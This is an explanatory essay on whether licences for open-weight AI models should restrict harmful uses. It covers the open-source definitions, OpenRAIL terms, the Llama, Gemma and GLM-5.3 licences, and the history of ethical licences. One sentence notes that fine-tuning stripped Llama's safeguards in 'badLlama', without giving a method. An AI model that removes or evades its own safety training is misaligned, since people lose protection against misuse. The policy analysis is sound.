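# Do AI's Distinctive Risks Justify Use Restrictions on Open-Weight Models?

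## What do open-source licences allow, and what is an open-weight model?

An open-source licence gives anyone legal permission to run, study, change and share software for any purpose. Linux, the operating system behind most of the world's phones and web servers, is released under such a licence. AI developers have borrowed the practice, and often the name, by posting models online for anyone to download. Many of them also forbid certain uses, such as developing weapons or running a power grid, though open-source licences don't allow such restrictions. The developers, lawyers and researchers who favour these restrictions argue that AI is dangerous in ways earlier software was not. Free-software and open-source organisations answer that licences are the wrong way to fight harmful uses.

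### What a person gets with the weights

An AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers, adjusted step by step during training to improve the model's outputs. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes them as the values that determine how a model turns a user's prompt into a response. Users receive them as files, with code to run them. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence terms and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data.

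With ChatGPT, by contrast, the weights stay on machines that OpenAI controls. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets one program use another). OpenAI can refuse a request or close the account. A developer loses these controls over any copy of a model that someone downloads. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that the company cannot see what users put into a downloaded copy of its Llama models or get out of it, unless they publish the material or send it to Meta. A developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks.

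Someone who has the model's files can run it on their own hardware. The smaller Llama models run on the chip of a PC or phone, while the larger ones need several graphics processors. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. Nobel and colleagues give the example of an engineer who retrains a general language model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove a developer's safeguards, as the makers of "badLlama" did with Llama. OpenAI offers fine-tuning too, but through its API, where it can bar some training material and customers must store their data on OpenAI's servers.

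Merging needs no further training. A user takes two models with the same architecture (the layout of their calculations), usually fine-tuned versions of one parent, and blends their weights. In the simplest case, each new weight is α times the weight in one model plus (1 − α) times the weight in the other, where the user picks α. People do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, according to *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of the technique, and merged models make up roughly 30% of those on a public leaderboard for open language models.

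Finally, the user can pass the model on, changed or not. Most of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced the site's downloads from 2020 to August 2025 and found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Among models less than a year old at the end of that period, lmstudio-community, an online group that republishes other people's models in compressed form, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 9.6%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the site, maps large family trees, some with long lines of models each fine-tuned from the one before. So a user often gets the weights from someone other than the original developer, which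 matters if that developer attaches conditions.

An outsider who has Llama 2's weights but not its training data can adjust the model, but cannot rebuild it on a different architecture or turn it into Llama 3. Nobel and colleagues compare a model to a baked cake, from which nobody can work back to the exact ingredients. Ordinary open-source software doesn't have this limit. Apple, for example, built Darwin, the base of macOS, from source code that others had published.

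### Permissive and copyleft licences

Copyright law gives a program's author control over copying, changing and distributing it. A licence is the author's permission to do those things. *Consume Open Source*, SK Telecom's guide for its programmers, points out that without a licence, only the copyright holder may use the code, however easy it is to download.

Under a permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0, the copyright holder allows any use and requires little more than keeping the notices with each copy. A company may improve the code and sell the result without disclosing its improvements. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to use the same licence and supply the source code. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License (GPL), written by Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the Free Software Foundation in the 1980s. Perens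 (1999) explains in *The Open Source Definition* that "copyleft" is Stallman's pun, because the licence leaves the right to copy in place.

Copyleft open-source licences impose real obligations, but only on how a person passes the program on. Someone who runs a modified GPL program privately has no obligations under the licence, whether they run it for a school or an arms factory.

### Why the founders refused to forbid even bad uses

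Stallman's movement lists four freedoms that software users should have. The first, called freedom zero, is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Stallman defends it in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* against developers who want to ban particular uses, without denying that some uses are terrible.

A licence term against fraud would add nothing, because fraud is already a crime and a free licence doesn't protect fraudsters from prosecution. Stallman expects a term against torture to fail, because states often condone torture, and a developer can enforce a licence only through the state's courts. A state that tortures would have the suit dismissed. Other uses are lawful but disputed. The animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spinal column. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals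 and does not want PETA to settle the question for everyone. If every developer added a ban of this kind, an operating system built from hundreds of components would come with many different prohibitions, and users would have to check them before each task. Stallman predicts that most users would give up and switch to proprietary software.

Stallman also objects to use restrictions on principle. He thinks the maker of a generally useful tool should not have the power to control what people do with it. People use pens to write orders to torture dissidents, yet nobody would accept a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write.

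In the essay, Stallman objects only to use restrictions in private licences, not to legislators outlawing a use or developers declining to write a function that lends itself to harm. These three are easy to confuse in arguments about AI, where "restricting" a model can mean a law against misuse, a safeguard that makes the model refuse a request, or a paragraph in a licence.

In 1997 Perens led Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a Linux system from free software. He turned similar ideas into guidelines for deciding which licences qualified as free. With small edits, these guidelines became the Open Source Definition, ten criteria that the non-profit Open Source Initiative applies to software licences. Two of the criteria directly concern use restrictions.

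Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that a project gains most when the widest range of people can contribute. Under this criterion, a licence may remind users of American export controls but may not include those controls in its own terms. Perens gives the example of a program from the University of California, Berkeley, whose licence barred the South African police from using it. He calls the sentiment laudable, but after apartheid ended, people who had acquired the program on those terms still had to attach the restriction to every version they derived from it.

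Under criterion 6, a licence may not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. According to the official annotation, the main aim was to prevent "license traps" that shut out commercial users. The annotation does not discuss dangerous uses, but Perens does in his own commentary. He writes that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group must have equal use of the software, since such quarrels belong "on the floor of Congress, not in software licenses". He leaves criminal uses to criminal law, and considers it a common misunderstanding that a licence needs to tell people not to commit crimes with the program.

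In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, a response to the release of Llama 2 in 2023, the Open Source Initiative gives another reason not to restrict use. Nobody can know in advance what a technology will be useful for. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. The organisation argues that even a term that only tells users to obey the law causes trouble, because laws differ between places and some are unjust.

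### "Open-weight" and "open source"

The Open Source Definition requires software to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would use to modify the program. The equivalent for a model was unclear, so in October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition. It requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, but they must describe it in detail.

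A model can therefore fail the definition because of what its developer withholds or because of its licence terms. Volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists the results. Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among those that passed. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, failed despite its permissive Apache 2.0 licence because Mistral released the weights without the data information and training code. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, would probably pass under a different licence, but its Responsible AI License (RAIL) forbids a list of harmful uses. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) confirms that RAIL terms are incompatible with the definition, and reports that some commentators find the definition conservative for that reason. Slashdot's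 *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the Free Software Foundation went further in 2026 and called RAIL licences unethical. The Open Source Initiative explains the lack of safety limits in its definition by saying that responsible use and government regulation are a separate conversation.

Models that meet the full open-source standard make up a shrinking share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, the first year in which merely open-weight models were downloaded more than truly open-source ones.

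### Llama 3.2 against the Open Source Definition

Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source, though its own FAQ calls the licence a "bespoke commercial license". Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, is a good test of that label because its licence combines several kinds of restriction. Nobel and colleagues checked the licence against eight of the ten criteria in the older definition of open source, which was written for software.

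| Criterion | Requirement in plain words | Finding of Nobel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone may give away or sell copies | Meets |
| 2 | Source comes in the form best suited to modification | Fails |
| 3 | Anyone may make and distribute modified versions | Meets |
| 5 | No discrimination against persons or groups | Fails |
| 6 | No discrimination against fields of use | Fails |
| 7 | The same rights pass to every recipient | Meets |
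| 8 | Rights do not depend on a particular product | Meets |
| 10 | Terms are technology-neutral | Fails |

Llama's licence fails criterion 5 because of a commercial restriction, meaning a term triggered by the size or type of a business rather than by the harm a use may do. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The licence also restricts use in the European Union, but it withholds rights only to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and people there may still use finished products that contain them. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* says the newer licences shut out everyone in the EU, which overstates the restriction for Llama 3.2.

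The use restrictions bear on Criterion 6. The agreement incorporates Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans a long list of activities. Many are crimes almost everywhere, such as terrorism and human trafficking, but others are often lawful, including military applications, espionage, the nuclear industry, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. According to Meta's FAQ, the policy prohibits an electric company from using Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid. In its review of the Llama 2 policy, the Open Source Initiative singled out infrastructure and controlled substances as areas where the banned uses might greatly benefit society.

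On criterion 2, Nobel and colleagues fault Meta for withholding the training data. SiliconANGLE (2024) suggested that Meta did so because it was then fighting lawsuits from publishers and authors over copyrighted material. The Open Source Initiative rejects the idea that training data is a model's source code, but it still asks for far more information about the data than Meta has disclosed.

Nobel and colleagues' finding on criterion 10 looks doubtful. They object that Llama's terms change when it is part of a product, because someone who receives it inside a finished product is exempt from the 700-million-user rule. But in the annotated definition, criterion 10 is mainly about licences that require a specific act of assent, such as a click, and Meta's agreement also binds people who simply use the model. The product exemption seems closer to the subject of criterion 8, which they count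 as met. Their overall verdict is the same either way, because a licence has to satisfy all ten criteria.

Nobel and colleagues note that, apart from the missing training data, Meta could fix most of these failures with small changes to its licence and no technical work. It could, for example, delete the Acceptable Use Policy. The dispute is over whether it should, and whether the rule that a licence may not forbid any use should apply to model weights at all. The older arguments do not settle this, because Stallman was thinking of text editors, compilers and kernels. Much of the case for freedom zero consists of predictions about programs like those: that the law already deals with the serious harms, that a licence term will not stop a determined wrongdoer, and that private bans will accumulate until the software is useless. Evidence could show whether these predictions hold for AI. The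 pen argument depends less on evidence, though even people who accept it might make an exception for a sufficiently dangerous tool.

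## How do use restrictions in AI model licences work?

Many licences that forbid harmful uses of AI models follow a design from the RAIL Initiative, a group formed in 2019 to promote use restrictions in AI licences and contracts. Its first licences covered source code and finished software, and in 2022 it helped BigScience write terms for the weights of BLOOM. The Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* then named the variants. A licence is a RAIL if it forbids certain uses and requires everyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same restrictions. It is an OpenRAIL if the material is also free of charge and recipients may otherwise relicense it on any terms they like. A final letter shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code.

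An OpenRAIL-M licence restricts only the model, so the developer can release the accompanying code as ordinary open source. BigCode, the research project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, released the model under an OpenRAIL-M licence and the code under Apache 2.0.

### Inside an OpenRAIL licence

BigScience (2022) adapted the BLOOM terms into OpenRAIL-M, a general licence that any developer could attach to any model. It starts much like a permissive licence. The user receives a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the model, and a patent licence that covers making and selling it. But the grant is subject to the other terms, including Attachment A, which lists thirteen things the user agrees not to do with the model or anything derived from it.

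Several of the thirteen restrictions depend on intention or harm. Users may not exploit minors, harass or defame people, spread verifiable falsehoods in order to hurt others, give out personal data that could harm someone, or manipulate a vulnerable group in a way likely to injure somebody. Two restrictions on discrimination are stricter because they also cover uses that are discriminatory only in effect. Users may not impersonate people without consent or publish generated material without disclosing that a machine made it. They also may not use the model for fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create binding obligations.

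Two more items ban uses across whole fields. One bans using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, regardless of how accurate it is or who supervises it. The other bans using it to produce information for the courts, law enforcement, or immigration or asylum procedures. The remaining item bans any use that breaks an applicable law.

The licence does not list weapons, malware or pathogens, and covers them only through its ban on illegal use. Its preamble gives racial discrimination and the misuse of sensitive information as examples of risk. The best-known use-restricting licence therefore deals mostly with everyday harms rather than the catastrophic ones often raised in arguments about open weights. BigCode added a ban on generating malware when it adapted the licence for StarCoder.

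Stallman objected that a licence term against conduct that is already criminal adds nothing. BigCode partly answers this in the FAQ for its own version of the licence, saying that some countries have no law against some of the listed uses and that a contract can set the same limits everywhere. This is a reasonable defence of the specific restrictions but not of the general ban on illegal use, which still varies with local law.

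The restrictions also cover most of what people make from the model. BigScience's definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned versions and separate models trained to imitate the original, for example on text the original generated (a technique called distillation). BigScience claims no rights in the model's output, but users may not use that output for a forbidden purpose.

The flow-down clause in paragraph 4 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the next person, notify that person, and give them a copy of the licence. Distribution includes offering the model through an API or a website, even if the weights stay on the provider's own servers.

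Copyleft terms also apply to every copy, but someone who distributes a modified OpenRAIL model has to pass on only the use restrictions. They can keep the new weights secret, charge for access or add further conditions. Unlike the GPL, the licence also governs private use, so a person who runs an OpenRAIL model at home must still obey all thirteen restrictions.

BigCode loosened the flow-down clause for StarCoder. A company may replace the licence's list of restrictions with a similar set that achieves the same purpose, and may put that set in its product documentation if its customer contracts refer to the documentation. This is easier for businesses with standard contracts, but after several rewordings the last user's terms may no longer match the first developer's.

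BigScience's licence gives a licensor little help in stopping a user who breaks its rules. No clause ends the licence for misuse. The only termination clause ends the patent licence of a user who sues someone by alleging that the model infringes a patent. A licensor could argue that a forbidden use never had permission, because the grant is conditional, but courts would have to decide whether such terms are binding.

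Paragraph 7 looks stronger because it reserves the licensor's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if someone violates the licence, and to update the model electronically. BigCode kept the right of remote restriction, but explains in its FAQ that the model contains no mechanism for shutting it off, though anyone hosting it behind an API can revoke a user's access key. Access to a downloaded copy can't be revoked this way.

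BigScience reserves no right to change the list of forbidden uses, but it requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, and a later version could come with a longer list. BigCode dropped this requirement from its own licence. A licensor can also relax the restrictions for one person. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* invites users to ask the licensor for authorisation if their project falls under a restriction but they think the project is harmless.

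### The Llama and Gemma terms

Meta and Google reserved more control. Meta keeps Llama 3.2's Acceptable Use Policy on a web page, separate from the licence. If a user breaches the agreement, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then delete the model. Anyone who redistributes Llama must display "Built with Llama" and include a copy of Meta's agreement, so each recipient gets Meta's own wording.

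Google's pre-2026 terms for its Gemma models were closer to OpenRAIL. They required redistributors to include the use restrictions in their own agreements as an enforceable provision, and they counted distilled models as derivatives. They also gave Google the right to restrict use remotely if it reasonably believed that someone was violating the agreement. Like Meta, Google could terminate the agreement for breach and demand deletion, and it listed the forbidden uses in a policy on its website.

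A list of prohibited uses on a company's website is easier to update than one attached to a fixed licence text, which helps if a new kind of misuse appears. But the user has to check the page for changes and is less certain what they agreed to. An order to delete the model depends on the user's cooperation.

### One base model, three later users

Suppose a laboratory releases a base language model. Ana fine-tunes it on Portuguese customer-service chats and posts the result. Ben merges Ana's model with a version of the same base that someone else fine-tuned on pharmacy leaflets, and posts the merged model. A company called Corvo then builds Ben's model into a chat app for pharmacy customers and runs it on its own servers.

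| Party | Duties if the base model has BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence | Duties if it has an MIT licence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Obey the thirteen restrictions; write them into the terms for the new model; give recipients notice and a copy of the licence; mark changed files; keep existing notices | Keep the copyright notice and licence text with each copy |
| Ben | The same, plus any further terms that came with either parent model | Keep the notices from both parents |
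| Corvo | Put the restrictions in its terms of service; tell customers that a machine writes the answers; get permission before the app gives medical advice | None while the weights stay on its servers; include the notice if it ships the weights inside the app |
| Corvo's customers | Obey the restrictions in the terms of service | None |

Ana can add conditions to her fine-tuned model under either licence. Under OpenRAIL-M, she could charge for the model or forbid its commercial use, as long as she keeps the original restrictions. Under MIT, she could adopt OpenRAIL's restrictions for her model, though the laboratory's original would remain free of them.

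Ben's position gets harder if the two parent models have different lists of restrictions. McDuff, a co-author of the RAIL Initiative's naming scheme, and other researchers conclude that the combined model will most likely have to comply with the stricter list. A GPL component may rule out an OpenRAIL licence. Ben can check two parents in an afternoon, but some models on Hugging Face descend from a long line of earlier models, and a merge can combine several such lines.

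Corvo has the most to lose because the licence bans all medical advice, including telling a customer whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. Neither Ana nor Ben can waive the ban, because both received the model subject to it. Corvo would have to ask the laboratory for permission, though it may never have dealt with the laboratory before. Under the MIT licence, Corvo would still have to comply with medical and consumer law, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission to offer the app.

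People can also fail to pass the restrictions on. If Ana mistakenly posts the fine-tuned model under the MIT licence, she breaches the original licence. Ben then downloads a model that appears to have no use restrictions, and he has no obvious reason to suspect that the original licence exists.

### How common the restrictions became

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, examined how widely such licences had spread and what they forbid. They used Hugging Face's data to count the licences on 174,163 model repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. They also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and interviewed four researchers and developers who had released projects under such terms. Several of them helped design the RAIL licences and so are not neutral about the idea, but the licence counts come from public data.

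In January 2024, 38.1% of the repositories had an Apache licence, 24.0% a RAIL licence, 17.5% an MIT licence and 7.5% a Creative Commons licence. The number with a RAIL licence had grown from 209 (1%) in September 2022 to 4,035 (10%) in January 2023 and 41,700 a year later. Another 3,566 repositories had Llama 2's licence, which also restricts use.

The 41,700 figure doesn't show how many developers chose to restrict use, because anyone who fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion had to keep the restrictions in its OpenRAIL licence. McDuff and colleagues found that text-to-image models were the most common type under these licences, which they attribute to Stable Diffusion. By downloads, RAIL licences ranked fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

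The counts are also nearly three years old, from before DeepSeek, Google and Meta decided to move to permissive licences. They show how quickly RAIL spread in its first years but can't establish its share in 2026.

Two researchers independently coded the 77 clauses, and their team reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all of the seven licences have terms on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most have one on privacy. Only some restrict medical or military uses. Nearly all the clauses are outright prohibitions, but a few have exceptions, such as one for medical advice given under professional supervision.

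In the interviews, developers said they wanted to release their work openly but worried about what people would do with it. A roboticist wanted a term against physical destruction, which existing licences lacked. Another interviewee said the team had neither expertise in licensing nor the resources to adapt a licence. All four interviewees had already chosen a restrictive licence, so the interviews cover only adopters' thinking and can't show how many other developers considered these terms and rejected them.

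McDuff and colleagues worry that a growing variety of licences will confuse users, a milder version of Stallman's prediction that private bans would accumulate. They propose a web tool that gives developers a shared core of restrictions and lets them add others by subject, with icons showing which subjects a licence covers. They also suggest software that scans a project's components for conflicting licence terms.

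Even licences with the OpenRAIL name can differ in important ways. According to the RAIL Initiative, Stable Diffusion's version, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, left out two of BigScience's restrictions: the duty to disclose that content is machine-generated, and the ban on impersonating people without consent, for which BigScience gives deepfakes as an example. The licence kept the restrictions on harassment and harmful falsehoods, which would cover many malicious deepfakes. Still, it seems odd for an image generator's licence to drop the clause that explicitly mentions deepfakes.

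### Use restrictions and commercial restrictions since 2022

A single licence can contain both a revenue threshold and a ban on surveillance. People often call both "restrictions", but the ban is aimed at misuse, while the threshold is a commercial restriction that protects the developer's income or bargaining position. A commercial restriction reduces misuse only if the businesses it applies to are also the ones through which misuse happens. A gang of fraudsters with no declared income would fall below any revenue threshold, while a hospital chain with a harmless scheduling tool may exceed it.

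Stability AI's licences for Stable Diffusion moved towards commercial terms. The first versions used the CreativeML licence, and versions 2 and XL used its successor, OpenRAIL++-M, according to SK Telecom's guide. In 2024 Stability AI introduced a Community License with separate grants for research, non-commercial and commercial use. It requires anyone distributing a product built on the models to display "Powered by Stability AI", and companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue need a paid licence. Stability AI still forbids certain uses, which it lists in a separate policy.

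Other developers dropped use restrictions. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a large text dataset for training language models, under its own ImpACT licence, which restricted uses and set stricter limits on redistribution when the assessed risk was higher. In 2024 the institute replaced it with a licence that requires attribution and forbids no uses. DeepSeek released its V3 model under custom terms that borrowed OpenRAIL's structure and also banned military use, then released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. In *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) credit that decision with leading many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025.

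Large American companies followed with permissive licences in 2026. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, without the old list of prohibited uses, and Brand and Lambert report that Meta has also switched to Apache 2.0. Nvidia adopted OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation published for models together with their data and code. These decisions don't automatically lift the restrictions on older models, so someone who builds on Llama 3.2 still has to follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy.

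Some of the strongest Chinese models instead have licences with new restrictions, most of them purely commercial. Willison (2026) quotes several in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, a programmer's running collection of licences that fall short of the Open Source Definition, and Brand and Lambert quote the clause from GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. The French company Mistral has also used a commercial clause of this kind.

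| Model | Who must act | What the licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Businesses whose product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" in the product |
| Devstral 2, from Mistral (December 2025) | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | Do not use the model under this licence at all |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | Sign a separate agreement with the developer, Moonshot AI |
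| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hosting businesses with over $10 billion in revenue in any 12 months | Pass a security review by Z.ai |

Hosting here means selling other people access to the model, or the ability to fine-tune it. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls Kimi K3's threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Even so, on the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to different hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot itself.

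The licence for MiniMax M3, another Chinese model from 2026, requires an agreement above a revenue threshold and prohibits a list of uses. Some new releases therefore still restrict uses, but among the best-known models the newest restrictions mainly limit who may profit from hosting.

### GLM-5.3's security review

The GLM-5.3 clause is harder to classify because it applies to businesses by size and type, as commercial restrictions do, but its requirement concerns safety. The wording closely follows Kimi K3's, but the threshold is 500 times higher and the clause requires a security review instead of a commercial agreement. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* says the model's cyber capability developed faster than the company expected.

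GLM-5.2 had a plain MIT licence, and the GLM-5.3 licence stays close to that text apart from the new clause. *GLM-5.3*, the Italian IT company noze's account of the release, describes two exemptions. A business does not count as a host if it only builds the model into particular features of a finished product, or if it only relays requests to a model that someone else runs.

A company that meets the definition must pass the review before using the model "for any commercial purpose". Read literally, this means a large cloud company would need approval not only to host GLM-5.3 but also to let its own programmers use it at work. Z.ai decides what the review involves, though the clause says it must do so reasonably. Brand and Lambert point out that it is also unclear whose revenue counts towards the threshold. The revenue of a company's "affiliates" is included, but the English text does not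 define the word, while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines.

The clause makes some sense as a safety measure. Few people own the hardware to run a model with about 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so many will use it through a host, which can screen customers and block accounts. But the clause covers only very large hosts. A smaller host needs no review, and neither does someone who rents the machines directly. Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out graphics processors, lists a suitable eight-processor machine at $38.96 an hour in late November. The licence also doesn't prohibit any specific use, so a person who used GLM-5.3 on such a machine to hack into a bank would commit a crime without breaching Z.ai's clause.

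The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash stayed under the MIT licence. Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) announced it under that licence, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) in the newsletter The Batch reported the same, and Spheron's guide still listed it under MIT after the November update. Anyone can host it without a review, whatever their revenue. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the larger model.

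## What is the argument that AI needs limits that other software does not?

With GLM-5.3, Z.ai was worried about hacking. Other developers restrict their models because of deepfakes, surveillance or unfair automated decisions. Most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. AI creates threats that ordinary software does not.
2. Releasing a model's weights openly makes those threats materially worse.
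3. A use restriction in the licence would reduce the threats.
4. The reduction would be worth more than the restriction costs.
5. Therefore, licences for model weights should restrict use.

Premises 3 and 4 would support a use restriction on any program, even a text editor. Premises 1 and 2 explain why developers should make an exception for AI, and also affect how much a restriction could achieve.

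Suppose that open release adds an expected harm H, and that a restriction prevents a fraction r of it but imposes a burden C in blocked legitimate uses and legal work. The restriction is worthwhile if rH > C. When H is very large, even a small r may be enough, so an advocate can admit that most wrongdoers will ignore the restriction. But H and r must describe the same harm, so the advocate should not multiply the harm terrorists could do by the rate at which companies comply. A company's lawyers may well stop it from using a model for illegal surveillance, but a terrorist group has no one in that role, so r for terrorism is probably close to zero.

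Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Premise 1 depends on how AI compares with older software that people could also misuse, such as hacking tools and image editors. Premise 2 depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) found the evidence too incomplete to determine this risk for several kinds of misuse. Premise 3 depends on whether courts would uphold the terms, users obey them and developers ever sue. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) found no model creator who had tried to enforce such terms in court. Premise 4 depends on the legitimate uses that the terms block and the cost of other measures that might prevent the same harm.

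### Licences as enforceable ethics guidelines

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which first circulated in 2020, gave the RAIL licences their theoretical basis. Several of its authors belong to the RAIL Initiative. The paper starts from the many AI ethics guidelines that companies and governments had published. These mostly agree on principles such as transparency and fairness, but the companies that adopt them also police themselves, which critics call "ethics washing". Legislation is also slow. The American competition regulator, for example, did not sue Facebook until December 2020 over, among other things, its 2012 purchase of Instagram. A developer can attach a licence without waiting for legislation.

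Contractor and colleagues give several reasons why AI in particular needs use restrictions. Programmers can systematically debug and test conventional software, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, and nobody can be certain how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs. Similar model architectures can also serve very different purposes, such as recognising faces, finding tumours in mammograms and detecting people from an unmanned vehicle. Few organisations can build their own large model if they dislike the terms of an existing one. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, reportedly cost more than $10 million.

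To show that licences could work, they turned ethical principles into contract terms. From the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, they derived a ban on spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". They also drafted clauses from IBM's FactSheets, which describe a model's tests and limits. One forbids using a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States to forecast weather elsewhere. Another forbids using an unreliable image captioner to describe scenes to blind people.

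The propaganda clause is aimed at people who deliberately misuse a capable model, while the weather clause is about a model that performs poorly for any user. This difference matters for premise 3. A propagandist would ignore both the clause and a warning in the documentation. A shipping company has good reason to avoid bad forecasts, so it would probably obey the weather clause, but it would probably also heed a plain warning.

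Contractor and colleagues expect companies to comply largely of their own accord, because their lawyers check the licence of any software they adopt. The paper's sample licence treats those who don't comply more harshly than OpenRAIL does. It lets the licensor respond to a forbidden use by ending the licence, disabling the software through built-in instructions, demanding the return of all copies and notifying everyone affected.

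The paper acknowledges that "licenses are only useful if they are enforced" and that a volunteer may be unable to sue a large corporation. Unenforced licences could become another form of ethics washing. The paper suggests publishing lists of violations and finding lawyers who would take cases without charge. It considers adoption perhaps the biggest challenge, since studies of open-source projects found that permissive licences attract more contributors and may lead people to abandon competing projects with stricter terms.

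In *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, Dodds (2022) agrees that licensing has a role but calls new licences "a sticking plaster" at best. Bad actors will ignore them, and nobody has an effective way to monitor how other people use a model. By the time the owner discovers a breach, most of the harm may have happened, and withdrawing permission does nothing for the victims. If a new harmful use emerges, the developer can add it to the next version of the licence, but existing users keep their old terms. The draft clauses are also vague, and Dodds asks who gets to define "untrustworthy information". Some researchers cannot choose a licence, because a funder requires a standard open one or their university owns the work.

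Dodds would rather regulate powerful general-purpose models like medicines or pesticides. Developers would first test them with users in a controlled setting, and the licence could come later, with terms based on the results.

Much of this criticism applies only to someone who expects licences to be enough on their own. Contractor and colleagues present them as a complement to legislation, and a clause that restrains some companies is useful even if criminals ignore it. The point about timing is harder to answer, because a trial before release can prevent harm while the developer still holds the only copy. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) argues for letting contributors change or withdraw a licence after release, partly because people misuse AI in ways its makers didn't foresee. That would solve the problem of outdated lists, but any business that had built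 on the model could suddenly lose its permission to use it.

### Restrictions on ordinary software

Programmers wanted to forbid bad uses of their software long before large AI models existed. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, added one sentence to the MIT licence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Fontana, in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, can't tell whether this was a joke, a political statement or both. Crockford refused many requests to remove the sentence, though he boasted of giving IBM and its "minions" permission to use one of his tools for evil.

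The sentence caused trouble for people who took licences seriously. In *Re: The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil* (2010), an exchange on a Debian mailing list, one participant complained that the wording was too vague for users to tell whether they were infringing. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects, accepted code under the licence for years but banned new uses in 2016 after a complaint that the term was hindering adoption.

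Others had more specific targets. MacSurfer mentions GPU, a peer-to-peer computing program whose 2006 licence forbade military use. Meeker (2019), in *Good and not Evil*, describes a wave of such licences from the late 2010s. The Anti-996 License required users to obey labour law, in protest at working from nine to nine, six days a week. A developer of Lerna, a JavaScript tool, barred organisations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and named sixteen of them, including Microsoft, UPS and Northeastern University. The project's maintainer soon reversed the change and called its impact "almost 100% negative".

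In September 2019, the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a software company where he had once worked, had a contract with ICE. He deleted the tools he had written for Chef's software. *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* (Ehmke, 2020) reports that the deletion broke software builds around the world until GitHub restored the code a few hours later. Within days, Ehmke launched the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Soon afterwards Ehmke launched the ethical source movement, which holds that developers should be able to prevent their work from being used for abuses.

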